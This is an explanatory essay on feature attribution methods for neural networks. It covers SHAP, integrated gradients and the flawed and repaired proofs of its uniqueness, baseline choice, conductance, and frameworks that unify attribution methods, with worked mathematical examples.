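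Because of these results, Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in publications that rely on SHAP. They quote other researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its demonstrated effectiveness, its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. They are right about the citations, but the discoveries are stronger evidence where later experiments confirmed them, because researchers then only needed SHAP to suggest where to look, and an occasional bad suggestion would do little harm. A rejected loan applicant has no later experiment to rely on, so a SHAP score of zero for the feature that decided the outcome is misleading.

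## Integrated gradients and the dispute over its uniqueness

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Gradients take much less, because one backward pass through a neural network gives the slope for every pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses gradients to build an attribution method called integrated gradients, and argues that it is the canonical way to satisfy a short list of axioms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the argument contains a false step. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) proves uniqueness in four other ways, each of which needs premises that were not in the original list.

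Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted the available experiments for testing attribution methods. If scrambling the highest-ranked pixels lowers the network's score, the ranking may be right, or the score may have fallen because the scrambled image is unlike the training data. They could not think of a test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or a damaged input.

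### Adding up gradients along a path

The plain gradient fails on a model with a single feature. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no attribution, even though changing x from the baseline of 0 raised the output from 0 to 1. This violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Guided backpropagation also violates this requirement.

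They also required implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. DeepLIFT avoids the flat-slope problem by using finite differences between the input and the baseline, which it passes back layer by layer. The chain rule makes ordinary gradients independent of how a network arranges its computation, but it does not hold for finite differences, so DeepLIFT can give different attributions for equivalent networks.

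Integrated gradients keeps true gradients and collects them all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point in brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope in feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x gets the full credit of 1.

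A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5 per cent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the accuracy because the attributions should add up to the difference in output.

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. Any path γ(t) that starts at x′ and ends at x defines an attribution method, known as a path method:

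Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. The attributions of all features add up to the integral of Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t). The integrand is the rate at which F(γ(t)) changes with t, so the integral is the total change, F(x) − F(x′). Linearity holds because the slope of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their slopes, and the dummy axiom holds because a feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero everywhere. None of this depends on the path, so these axioms are no reason to prefer the straight line.

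Regardless of whether it is unique, the method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a fault in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions even though they had different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### Where it disagrees with the Shapley value

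The model f = x₁x₂² goes from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the point (1, 1). On the straight line between them, both features equal α, which goes from 0 to 1. The slope in x₁ is x₂² = α², which averages 1/3, and the slope in x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which averages 2/3. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ a third of the credit and x₂ two thirds.

The Shapley value with the same baseline gives them 1/2 each, because whichever feature arrives second gets all the credit.

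Both results are averages of slopes along paths. The two orders of arrival correspond to two paths along the edges of a square, one through (1, 0) and the other through (0, 1), whereas integrated gradients uses the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi described how to get from one result to the other by dividing each feature's change into m equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and computing the Shapley values. The share of x₁ is 1/2 when m = 1 and 5/12 when m = 2, and it approaches 1/3 as m grows because random routes through a fine grid stay close to the diagonal.

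Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and the symmetry axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that each method also satisfies an axiom that the other does not. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. For example, the function (x₁ + x₂)³ has an output of 216 at (5, 1). Integrated gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value attributes 170 and 46.

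Proportionality also settles the case of x₁x₂², even though x₁x₂² is not a function of a sum, when we combine it with completeness, linearity and affine scale invariance, the requirement that a change of units leaves attributions unchanged. We can show this with the model (ax₁ + bx₂)³ at (1, 1), where a and b are positive. If we rescale the features to ax₁ and bx₂, their values are a and b, and the model is the cube of their sum. By proportionality and completeness, x₁ gets a(a + b)², which is a³ + 2a²b + ab². The original model expands to a³x₁³ + 3a²b·x₁²x₂ + 3ab²·x₁x₂² + b³x₂³. By linearity, the attributions to x₁ from these four terms must add up to the same total for every a and b, so the coefficients of ab² must match. The term 3ab²·x₁x₂² must therefore contribute ab² to x₁, a third of the term's value.

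The Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, one of the extra axioms behind Baseline Shapley. The axiom requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that feature's attribution either. Integrated gradients violates this. Suppose the model outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of zero and x₂ fixed at 1. At x₁ = 0.9, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 0.9 to x₁. At x₁ = 1.1, x₂ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₂ and nothing to x₁. The Shapley value splits the output equally in both cases.

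Someone looking for the bottleneck would prefer the first answer, while someone who thinks both features were needed would prefer the second. Sundararajan and colleagues found the choice somewhat subjective. The example also shows how unstable the attributions can be. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that in networks with ReLUs or maxima, a small change in the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the attributions, although this change is limited if the network's gradient changes smoothly.

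### Choosing the baseline

If we move the baseline for x₁x₂² from (0, 0) to (1, 0), x₁ is the same in the baseline and the input, so its attribution is 0 and, by completeness, x₂'s is 1. Shapley values give the same attributions because only one feature changes. With a baseline of (0, 1), x₁ gets all the credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to pick a baseline where the output is close to zero, which does not help here because the output is exactly zero at all three baselines. They also wanted the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, because a low score alone is not enough. For example, a slightly altered picture of a microscope can get an elephant score of zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. They suggested solid black for images and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. They acknowledged that random noise has no more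 signal than black but noted that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, and visual clarity was also the main argument for guided backpropagation.

With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a blackbird's black feathers can get no credit for the label "blackbird". According to the review by Lundstrom and colleagues, a TensorFlow tutorial averages the results for a black and a white baseline. Erion and co-workers preferred to average over images from the training set, arguing that solid colours are unlike anything the model has seen. Sturmfels and co-workers investigated blurred images and two kinds of noise. Xu and co-workers replaced the straight line with a path that gradually unblurs the image.

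Averaging attributions over several baselines requires the user to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single point. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the attributions then sum to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines, which is an adapted form of completeness, and that adapted versions of the other axioms also hold. For x₁x₂², averaging over (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives attributions of 1/6 and 5/6.

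*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) warns that neither zeros nor feature averages are always a good baseline for tabular data. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) describes earlier advice on baselines as based on experience with little theory, and uses the Shapley value to seek a better-founded one. The baseline would then depend on a theory that itself leaves open how to represent missing features.

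### The original argument for uniqueness

The argument of 2017 borrowed from the economics of cost-sharing. Several parties each demand some amount of a service, the total cost depends on all the amounts, and a rule divides the bill. A party's demand corresponds to a feature's value, the cost to the model's output and the shares to attributions. Integrated gradients corresponds to a rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. Spelled out, the premises were:

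1. A good attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance.
2. In cost-sharing, the economist Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that only path methods satisfy these axioms.
3. Attribution is mathematically the same problem as cost-sharing with a baseline of zero, so Friedman's theorem applies to neural networks.
4. Attributions should obey the symmetry axiom, and among path methods only the straight line guarantees that they do.

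Integrated gradients is therefore the only path method that satisfies all the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues added that an average over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can satisfy them too. They set the Shapley value aside for two sensible practical reasons that are not among the axioms. Computing it takes many runs of the network, since even a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 features, and those runs use mixtures of the input and the baseline that may look like nothing in the training data.

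### Where the argument fails

Friedman's theorem is correct for the problem he studied. He considered smooth cost functions that are zero at zero demand and never decrease as demand rises. He also required every share of the cost to be zero or positive, which is reasonable when extra demand cannot lower the cost. Under those conditions, a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction between the baseline and the input.

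Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Their outputs can fall when a feature rises, so attributions have to be negative at times. Once negative attributions are possible, the axioms no longer rule out paths that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues gave a counterexample with the model x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). Their path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0):

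| Stretch of the path | Change in output | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ rises to 1 while x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ rises to 1 while x₂ = 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| x₂ falls to 0 while x₁ = 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Like every path method, this one satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. On any monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), x₂ stays at 0, so both features get 0. Averaging over monotone paths therefore can't produce this method's attributions of 1 and −1. The method satisfies the axioms even though Friedman's theorem excludes it, so the third premise is false.

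Perhaps only path methods satisfy the axioms if "path" is defined loosely enough to include the detour. Friedman's theorem does not establish this, and Lundstrom and colleagues left it as an open conjecture. They could prove the weaker result that a feature's attribution can depend on the model only through the slope in that feature. If two models have the same slope in x₁ everywhere, their difference does not depend on x₁, so by the dummy axiom and linearity x₁ must get the same attribution in both. The axioms do not determine how to combine the slopes at different points.

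Lerma and Lucas (2021) had already challenged the fourth premise in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. The 2017 proof took a path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) on which one feature runs ahead of another, and constructed a model, symmetric in the two features, for which that path gives them unequal credit. This excludes every path between those two points except the straight line. But the symmetry axiom applies only when both features have the same baseline value and the same input value, so Lerma and Lucas noted that a method could take the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others. For the model x₁x₂ at (1, 2), it could change x₁ first and then x₂, giving attributions of 0 and 2 where integrated gradients gives 1 and 1. Lerma and Lucas called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to abandon straight lines, which remain the simplest choice,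 although simplicity does not prove that the axioms require them.

Sundararajan and Najmi had meanwhile offered a second proof, based on proportionality. They claimed that any method with linearity and affine scale invariance can be written as the difference between two cost-sharing solutions, so cost-sharing theorems apply to it. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted this with a one-feature method that returns F(x′) − F(x), the negative of the correct attribution. It satisfies both axioms, but it gives a negative share for every rising cost function, which no cost-sharing solution may do. Completeness would exclude this method, but the claim did not assume completeness. Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness result for Baseline Shapley relies on the same reduction.

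The missing premise is a mild one that Lundstrom and colleagues called non-decreasing positivity. If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, no feature may get a negative attribution. The detour breaks this rule, because x₁x₂ never falls as either feature rises from 0 to 1, yet x₂ gets −1. If a smooth model does fall in places, adding a steep enough linear function makes the sum rise everywhere, so Friedman's theorem applies to the sum. Subtracting the linear function then gives the result for the original model. With this extra axiom, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. That family includes integrated gradients, the Shapley value and infinitely many other methods.

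### Four repaired proofs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn worked with two classes of model. The first is analytic functions, which a Taylor series reproduces exactly around each point, and it includes networks built from smooth units. The second, wider class also allows ReLUs, and therefore includes maxima and networks such as standard image classifiers.

| Added idea | Full list of axioms | Models |
|---|---|---|
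| One path | Completeness, linearity, dummy axiom, non-decreasing positivity, symmetry axiom, affine scale invariance; the method must use a single monotone path | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy axiom, symmetric monotonicity; for ReLU networks, either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of symmetric monotonicity that allows for kinks | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
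| Splitting by exponents | A rule for products of powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation | Analytic functions |

For ReLU networks, the theorems hold only where integrated gradients is defined. It is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because the function has no gradient anywhere on the straight line between them.

The single-path proof is closest to the 2017 argument, and affine scale invariance closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. Shifting and rescaling the units of each feature can turn any baseline into (0, …, 0) and any input into (1, …, 1), provided that every feature differs between the two. The path between those two points then determines the path everywhere else. Since all features now have equal values at each point, the symmetry axiom applies and forces the path to be the diagonal. The user must accept that units are irrelevant, which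 is easy, and must also use a single path instead of averaging over several. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the single-path restriction on the grounds that it requires less computation. Without this restriction, the Shapley value also satisfies everything on the list, so integrated gradients is distinguished here by needing less computation.

To accept proportionality, users must treat features as amounts of the same thing. If three investors put money into a common fund and the return depends only on the total, paying them in proportion to their stakes is fair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more natural there than in machine learning. It might suit pixel brightness, but it is hard to see why it should apply to age and income. Users also cannot limit it to models that add up similar quantities, because the other axioms extend its consequences to models that don't,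 as the derivation for x₁x₂² showed.

Symmetric monotonicity compares slopes, even across different features and models. A feature's attribution per unit is its attribution divided by its change from its baseline value. If the slope of model F in feature i is no greater than the slope of model G in feature j everywhere in the box between baseline and input, then the attribution per unit of i in F may not exceed that of j in G. A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution.

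This axiom determines the split of x₁x₂². The slope of that model in x₁ is x₂², and the model x₂³/3 has the same slope in its only feature. So x₁ in the first model must get the same attribution as x₂ in the second, which is 1/3 by completeness. Anyone who accepts the axiom must therefore reject the Shapley value's 1/2. But in x₁x₂², one can set x₂ to 1 first, and x₁ then raises the output by a full point, while x₂³/3 has no second feature to set. Some users will care about this difference, but accepting the axiom means giving it no weight.

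The proof from exponents begins with products such as (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x′₂). The Shapley value divides the output equally between the two features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this naive because one factor appears a hundred times and the other once, so their rule assigns 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. Taylor polynomials are sums of such products, so the rule extends to every analytic function once we require that the attributions for increasingly accurate polynomial approximations converge to the attribution for the function. They also show that if each ReLU is replaced by a smooth approximation, the network's integrated gradients converge to those of the original network as the approximation sharpens. The proof is sound, but its premise is what integrated gradients already does to products of powers, so it offers little to someone who isn't already inclined to use the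 method.

Unlike the original, all four proofs are valid for the models they cover. The justification now rests on the added axioms, which are preferences rather than facts about networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly doubt that there is a single best attribution method. They point out that cost-sharing theorists have shown no rule can have every desirable property, and they recommend their axioms as a guide to where integrated gradients is suitable. The four proofs show how to attribute the output once someone has chosen a baseline, but they don't determine which baseline to choose.

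### Attribution inside the network

The same calculus applies to a network's internal units. Split the network into a first part, which computes the activations h of some layer from the input, and a second part G, which computes the output from h. As the input moves in a straight line from baseline to input, each activation traces a course of its own. The contribution of unit j is

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ · dhⱼ/dt dt.

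Dhamdhere and co-workers introduced this quantity in 2018 and called it conductance. It satisfies completeness, so the contributions of all units in a layer add up to the change in output.

Conductance is a path method in the space of activations, but its path is the one the activations follow as the input changes, which need not be straight or even monotone. Suppose a single input x goes from 0 to 1, two units compute h₁ = x and h₂ = 4x(1 − x), and the output is h₁h₂. The second unit rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, so the activations start at (0, 0) and end at (1, 0). The conductances are 2/3 and −2/3, whereas a straight line between the same two activation vectors would give both units zero. The activation path resembles the detour in the counterexample to Friedman's theorem, and Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that non-monotone path methods can be useful. The repaired uniqueness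 proofs therefore do not justify conductance as an attribution to activations, because they assume axioms that conductance can violate.

It has some experimental support instead. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the units of ResNet-152, an image classifier, by average conductance and switched them off in order. In a convolutional layer, switching off the highest-ranked units first quickly ruined accuracy, while switching off the lowest-ranked first did less damage than switching off units at random. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference.

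They also adapted the method to find units responsible for one part of an image. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked units by contribution to the attributions around one light and removed the top 1 per cent. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attributions moved to the other light. Removing the top 1 per cent ranked by ordinary conductance lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions. The ruined accuracy is independent evidence that the ranking finds important units. The shift between traffic lights is weaker evidence, because the researchers also measured it with integrated gradients.

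*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for applying integrated gradients directly between hidden layers to analyse circuits. To map how features in one layer influence those in the next, researchers need to measure how strongly each pair interacts, and the interactions are usually non-linear. In this use, the method's straight-line path runs between activation vectors rather than between inputs. According to the post, Marks and co-workers had already applied the method to internal features in 2024, when they studied circuits of sparse-autoencoder features in language models.

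The theoretical argument relies on an axiom about coordinates. The activations of a hidden layer form a vector, which researchers can describe with any set of perpendicular axes. If they rotate the axes until one points along the activation vector, that axis should get all the credit, since the activation has no component along any other. Apollo Research argues that only integrated gradients satisfies this axiom in addition to the four axioms of 2017. For monotone paths with a baseline of zero, this is because every component in the rotated coordinates, except the one along the activation vector, begins and ends at zero. A monotone path cannot move such a component away from zero and back, so it has to follow the straight line.

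This argument suits hidden layers much better than inputs, where a rotated axis would be a meaningless mixture of features such as age and income. But the published proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, so it repeats the 2017 error. Adding non-decreasing positivity would fix that step.

Integrated gradients also takes less computation when there are many pairs to measure. For layers with d features, testing each pair by switching features off takes about d² runs of the network, while integrated gradients takes about d times the number of steps along the line. With 1,000 features and 50 steps, switching features off takes a million forward passes, and integrated gradients takes 50,000 forward and backward passes. For a single pair, switching the feature off is faster.

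Choosing a baseline is no easier inside a network. The seemingly natural choice of zero can be inconsistent from one layer to the next, because a layer of sigmoid units outputs 0.5 when its inputs are zero. The average activation over the training data has the same problem, because the average output of a non-linear layer is generally not its output for the average input. When the baselines are inconsistent, attributions into a layer do not add up to the activations that researchers go on to attribute further. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

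The coordinate axiom also gives all the credit for a single input to the direction of the activation vector, so every activation would count as its own feature. To find directions that the network reuses, researchers have to combine results from many inputs. Positive and negative attributions can cancel in a plain average, so Apollo Research squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. It found no case where this misses an important connection, provided the features are well chosen. But the combined attributions no longer satisfy completeness. Apollo Research had defended that axiom as what keeps attributions properly normalised, though one commenter on the post did not want it.

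## Frameworks that write many attribution methods as one formula

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different attributions for x₁x₂² but the same ones for f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, the model used earlier to explain Shapley values. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both give 4 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. Two simpler methods, occlusion and gradient times input, give 5 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how far the output falls, which is 6 − 1 = 5 for x₁ and 6 − 3 = 3 for x₂. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value, here 1, by the model's slope in that feature, which is 3 + 2 = 5 for x₁ and 1 + 2 = 3 for x₂.

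Nobody disputes the terms 3x₁ and x₂. All these methods give the 3 to x₁ and the 1 to x₂, and they differ only in how they credit the interaction of 2:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Share of the interaction credited to each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one feature to the baseline | 3 | 1 | None |
| Shapley value, integrated gradients | 4 | 2 | Half |
| Occlusion, gradient times input | 5 | 3 | All |

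Several research groups have built general formulas that each cover many attribution methods. A common formula makes methods easier to compare, but it might not give a reason to prefer one of them.

### Removing features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, started from the observation that many methods simulate the removal of features. They described 26 methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation tests, by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it turns the results into one number per feature. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, built on the same three choices and catalogued methods by them. Some examples are:

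| Method | How it removes features | What it explains | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Inserts a baseline value | One output | Removes one feature at a time |
| KernelSHAP | Draws values independently of the known features | One output | Shapley average |
| SAGE | Draws values given the known features | Error over a dataset | Shapley average |
| Permutation importance | Shuffles a feature's values across the data | Error over a dataset | Removes one feature at a time |
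| LOCO | Trains a new model without the feature | Error over a dataset | Removes one feature at a time |

The choice of behaviour can change an attribution as much as the choice of summary. Suppose the correct answer in the running example was 3, so the model's output of 6 was too high. We now explain the reduction in squared error instead of the output. The error is 9 with neither feature, 0 with x₁ alone, 4 with x₂ alone and 9 with both. The Shapley values are 2 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, so x₂ harmed the prediction even though it raised the output.

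These choices help users rule out methods that don't address their question. For example, a score that measures error over a whole dataset doesn't explain why a bank refused one applicant's loan. Within one kind of behaviour, though, the framework only lists options. It includes both conditional and marginal value functions, and it covers both occlusion and SHAP. Its table has a column for how each method represents a missing feature, but this doesn't settle the dispute over how to represent one.

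### Approximating the model nearby

An explanation can also be a simple model that approximates a complicated model f near a particular input x₀. LIME was designed to work this way. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extended the idea to other methods and called it local function approximation. The explanation is the model g, from a class G of simple models such as linear ones, that minimises the average of a loss ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random displacements ξ from x₀. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood. Different methods use different neighbourhoods and losses.

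Three linear explanations of the running example show what the neighbourhood does. On the square where both features lie between 0 and 1, their errors are:

| Linear explanation | Where it fits | Largest error | Location of that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 + 5x₁ + 3x₂ | Very close to (1, 1), from the gradient | 2 | (0, 0) |
| 4x₁ + 2x₂ | Exactly at (0, 0) and (1, 1), from the Shapley values | 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
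| −0.5 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ | As well as possible over the whole square | 0.5 | All four corners |

No linear model can keep its error below 0.5 everywhere on this square. For any linear model, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For f, the two sums are 6 and 4. The sizes of the errors at the four corners must therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

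Han and co-workers proved a general version of this, which they called a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over the whole input space. In the example, d(f, G) is 0.5. For any explanation g* whose error stays below some small ε throughout one neighbourhood of an input, there is another neighbourhood of that input in which the largest error of g* is at least d(f, G).

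The proof starts from the input where g* has its largest error. That error is at least d(f, G), because even the best model in the class has an error that large somewhere. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from x₀ to that input, sampled uniformly. Because it contains that input, the largest error in it is at least d(f, G). The proof requires no assumptions about the form of the model or its inputs.

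The theorem rules out an explanation that is accurate everywhere, unless the model is simple enough to belong to G. This is less discouraging than the theorem's name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood is a line towards the point where the explanation is least accurate, and that point may be an input that never occurs. The theorem applies to every g*, so it does not count against any particular method. In practice, a user has to specify the neighbourhood before asking which explanation is best.

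Han and co-workers proposed narrowing the choice of method by requiring that a method recover the model exactly whenever the model belongs to the class of simple models. This criterion is easy to defend, but it does not rule out any of four common methods in the running example. For the linear model 3x₁ + x₂, occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all return 3 and 1. They give different results only when the model has an interaction, which a linear explanation has no term to represent.

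### Splitting the output into separate effects

Two frameworks published in 2023 deal with the interaction directly. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the model in a Taylor series around the baseline b. This writes the output as f(b) plus a sum of terms, each of which is a constant times

(x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ · (x₂ − b₂)^κ₂ · … · (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ,

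where the exponents κ are whole numbers. If only one feature has a positive exponent, the term belongs to that feature's independent effect. If several do, the term is an interaction between them, and it vanishes as soon as any one of those features returns to its baseline value. Adding up the terms for each feature and each group gives

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ψ(j) + Σ_S wᵢ,S J(S),

where aᵢ is the attribution for feature i, ψ(j) is the independent effect of feature j, J(S) is the interaction of group S, and the weights are the shares that the method passes to feature i. In the running example, the independent effects are 3 and 1, and the interaction is 2. Occlusion uses a weight of 1 for the interaction, and the Shapley value uses 1/2.

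The Shapley value and integrated gradients can divide a term differently when it has exponents greater than one. For the term x₁²x₂x₃², the Shapley value gives each feature a third, while integrated gradients gives them 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Occlusion gives the whole term to each of the three features, so its attributions add up to three times the term.

Deng and colleagues then judged the fourteen methods by three principles. The methods include two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the deep Taylor rule, which is explained at the end of this section.

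| Principle | Requirement | Methods that fail it, according to Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low approximation error | The attributions cover nearly all the terms | Gradient times input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |
| No unrelated allocation | A term gives credit only to features that appear in it | Occlusion of patches, LRP-αβ, deep Taylor |
| Complete allocation | The shares of each term add up to that term | Occlusion of single features and of patches, prediction difference |

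Six methods pass all three: the Shapley value, integrated gradients, expected gradients (which averages integrated gradients over several baselines), Deep SHAP and two versions of DeepLIFT.

These principles are a weaker reason to choose a method than they seem, because two of them are old axioms applied to one term at a time. Forbidding unrelated allocation is the dummy axiom, and complete allocation is the completeness axiom, so any linear method that satisfies those axioms also satisfies the two principles. A user who doubts completeness gets no new argument for it. The Shapley value and integrated gradients also do equally well on the principles, although they allocate most interactions differently. Deng and colleagues accept that a method can satisfy the principles without being ideal.

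Deng and colleagues' verdict on gradient times input depends on the point around which the function is expanded. They fault the method for leaving out all the higher-order terms, but their proof for this method expands around the input rather than the baseline. With an expansion around a baseline of zero, the method leaves out no terms in the running example. It gives attributions of 5 and 3, counting the interaction twice, as occlusion does. In general, it multiplies each term by the feature's exponent κᵢ, whereas integrated gradients multiplies each term by κᵢ divided by the sum of the exponents. Under this expansion, gradient times input fails the test of complete allocation but passes the test of low approximation error.

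Most theorems about methods that work backwards through a network cover only a single layer, so they may not hold across several. Under the theorem for Deep SHAP, each feature in an interaction receives an equal share of it. Sundararajan and Najmi used the example x₁x₂x₃ to show that this is false across several layers.

Deng and colleagues tested whether methods that satisfy their three principles also score well on two existing measures of quality. The first, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that a perturbation actually causes. Methods that satisfy all three principles usually had lower infidelity. In the running example, occlusion correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature alone, but it predicts a fall of 8 when both are removed, and the true fall is 6. The Shapley value is exact for removing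 both and wrong by 1 for removing either alone. Which method has lower infidelity therefore depends on how often the test removes features together. Deng and colleagues removed square blocks of pixels, which favors methods whose attributions add up to the total change in output. The second measure was whether the highest-ranked pixels fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. Methods that satisfy all three principles did slightly better on average, though Deng and colleagues note that people's ideas of where an object is may not match the network's reasoning.

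Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, arrived at the same split of the output by another route and showed that it is the only one with certain properties. For a group S of features, they define the synergy as

φ_S(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · F(x_T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, and x_T keeps the features in T and sets the rest to their baseline values. Synergies are the weights of the elementary games in the proof of Shapley's theorem, now treated as functions of the input, so the pair in the running example again gets 2. Deng and colleagues proved that their interactions J(S) equal the same quantity, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend.

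Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorem concerns methods that report an interaction for every group of features. Only the synergies satisfy four requirements:

- The interactions of all groups add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- A group that contains an unused feature has no interaction.
- If a function has no interaction for some group, adding it to a model leaves that group's interaction unchanged.
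- If a group's features have no effect while all other features stay at the baseline, the group has no interaction.

This is a derivation, and its premises are mild for anyone who accepts that a baseline represents the absence of features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that some models may have no input that represents absence, and that these methods may then be unsuitable. They derive effects for every group of features, but an attribution has to reduce these to one number per feature, and the theorem does not determine how.

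The Taylor argument in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's exponent-based proof for integrated gradients works for any linear method that meets the same continuity requirement. For analytic functions, such a method is fully determined by how it divides products of powers such as x₁²x₂. These methods therefore differ only in how they divide those products, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn would choose between them based on the context of use.

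The framework is more useful for methods that report interactions as well as single features, where it revealed a fault in one method, explained why it is a fault, and suggested a repair. That method, integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. In the running example it assigns only 1, half of the interaction, to the pair and adds 0.5 to each single feature, although 2x₁x₂ contains no effect of either feature alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn corrected this by assigning each effect of one or two features entirely to that feature or pair and using integrated Hessians only for the effects of larger groups. They also designed a new method, Sum of Powers. When it reports nothing larger than pairs, it divides x₁²x₂x₃ among the three pairs in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2, with the smallest share for the pair that lacks x₁.

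### The interaction depends on the method of removal

So far, the interaction has been 2 because absent features took the value 0. Gevaert and Saeys studied other ways of removing features. Their canonical additive decomposition uses any removal rule to split the model into a sum of functions, one for each group of features. They proved that every valid additive split of this kind is an instance of their construction.

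Suppose that both features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that we remove a feature by averaging over its values. The running example then splits into

f = 2.5 + (4x₁ − 2) + (2x₂ − 1) + 2(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½).

At (1, 1) the parts are 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5. The interaction has shrunk from 2 to 0.5, although the model is the same. Splitting it equally between the two features gives Shapley values of 2.25 and 1.25, which add up to the difference between the output of 6 and the average of 2.5. The size of the interaction depends on how we represent an absent feature, so we have to agree on that before we can decide how to divide the interaction.

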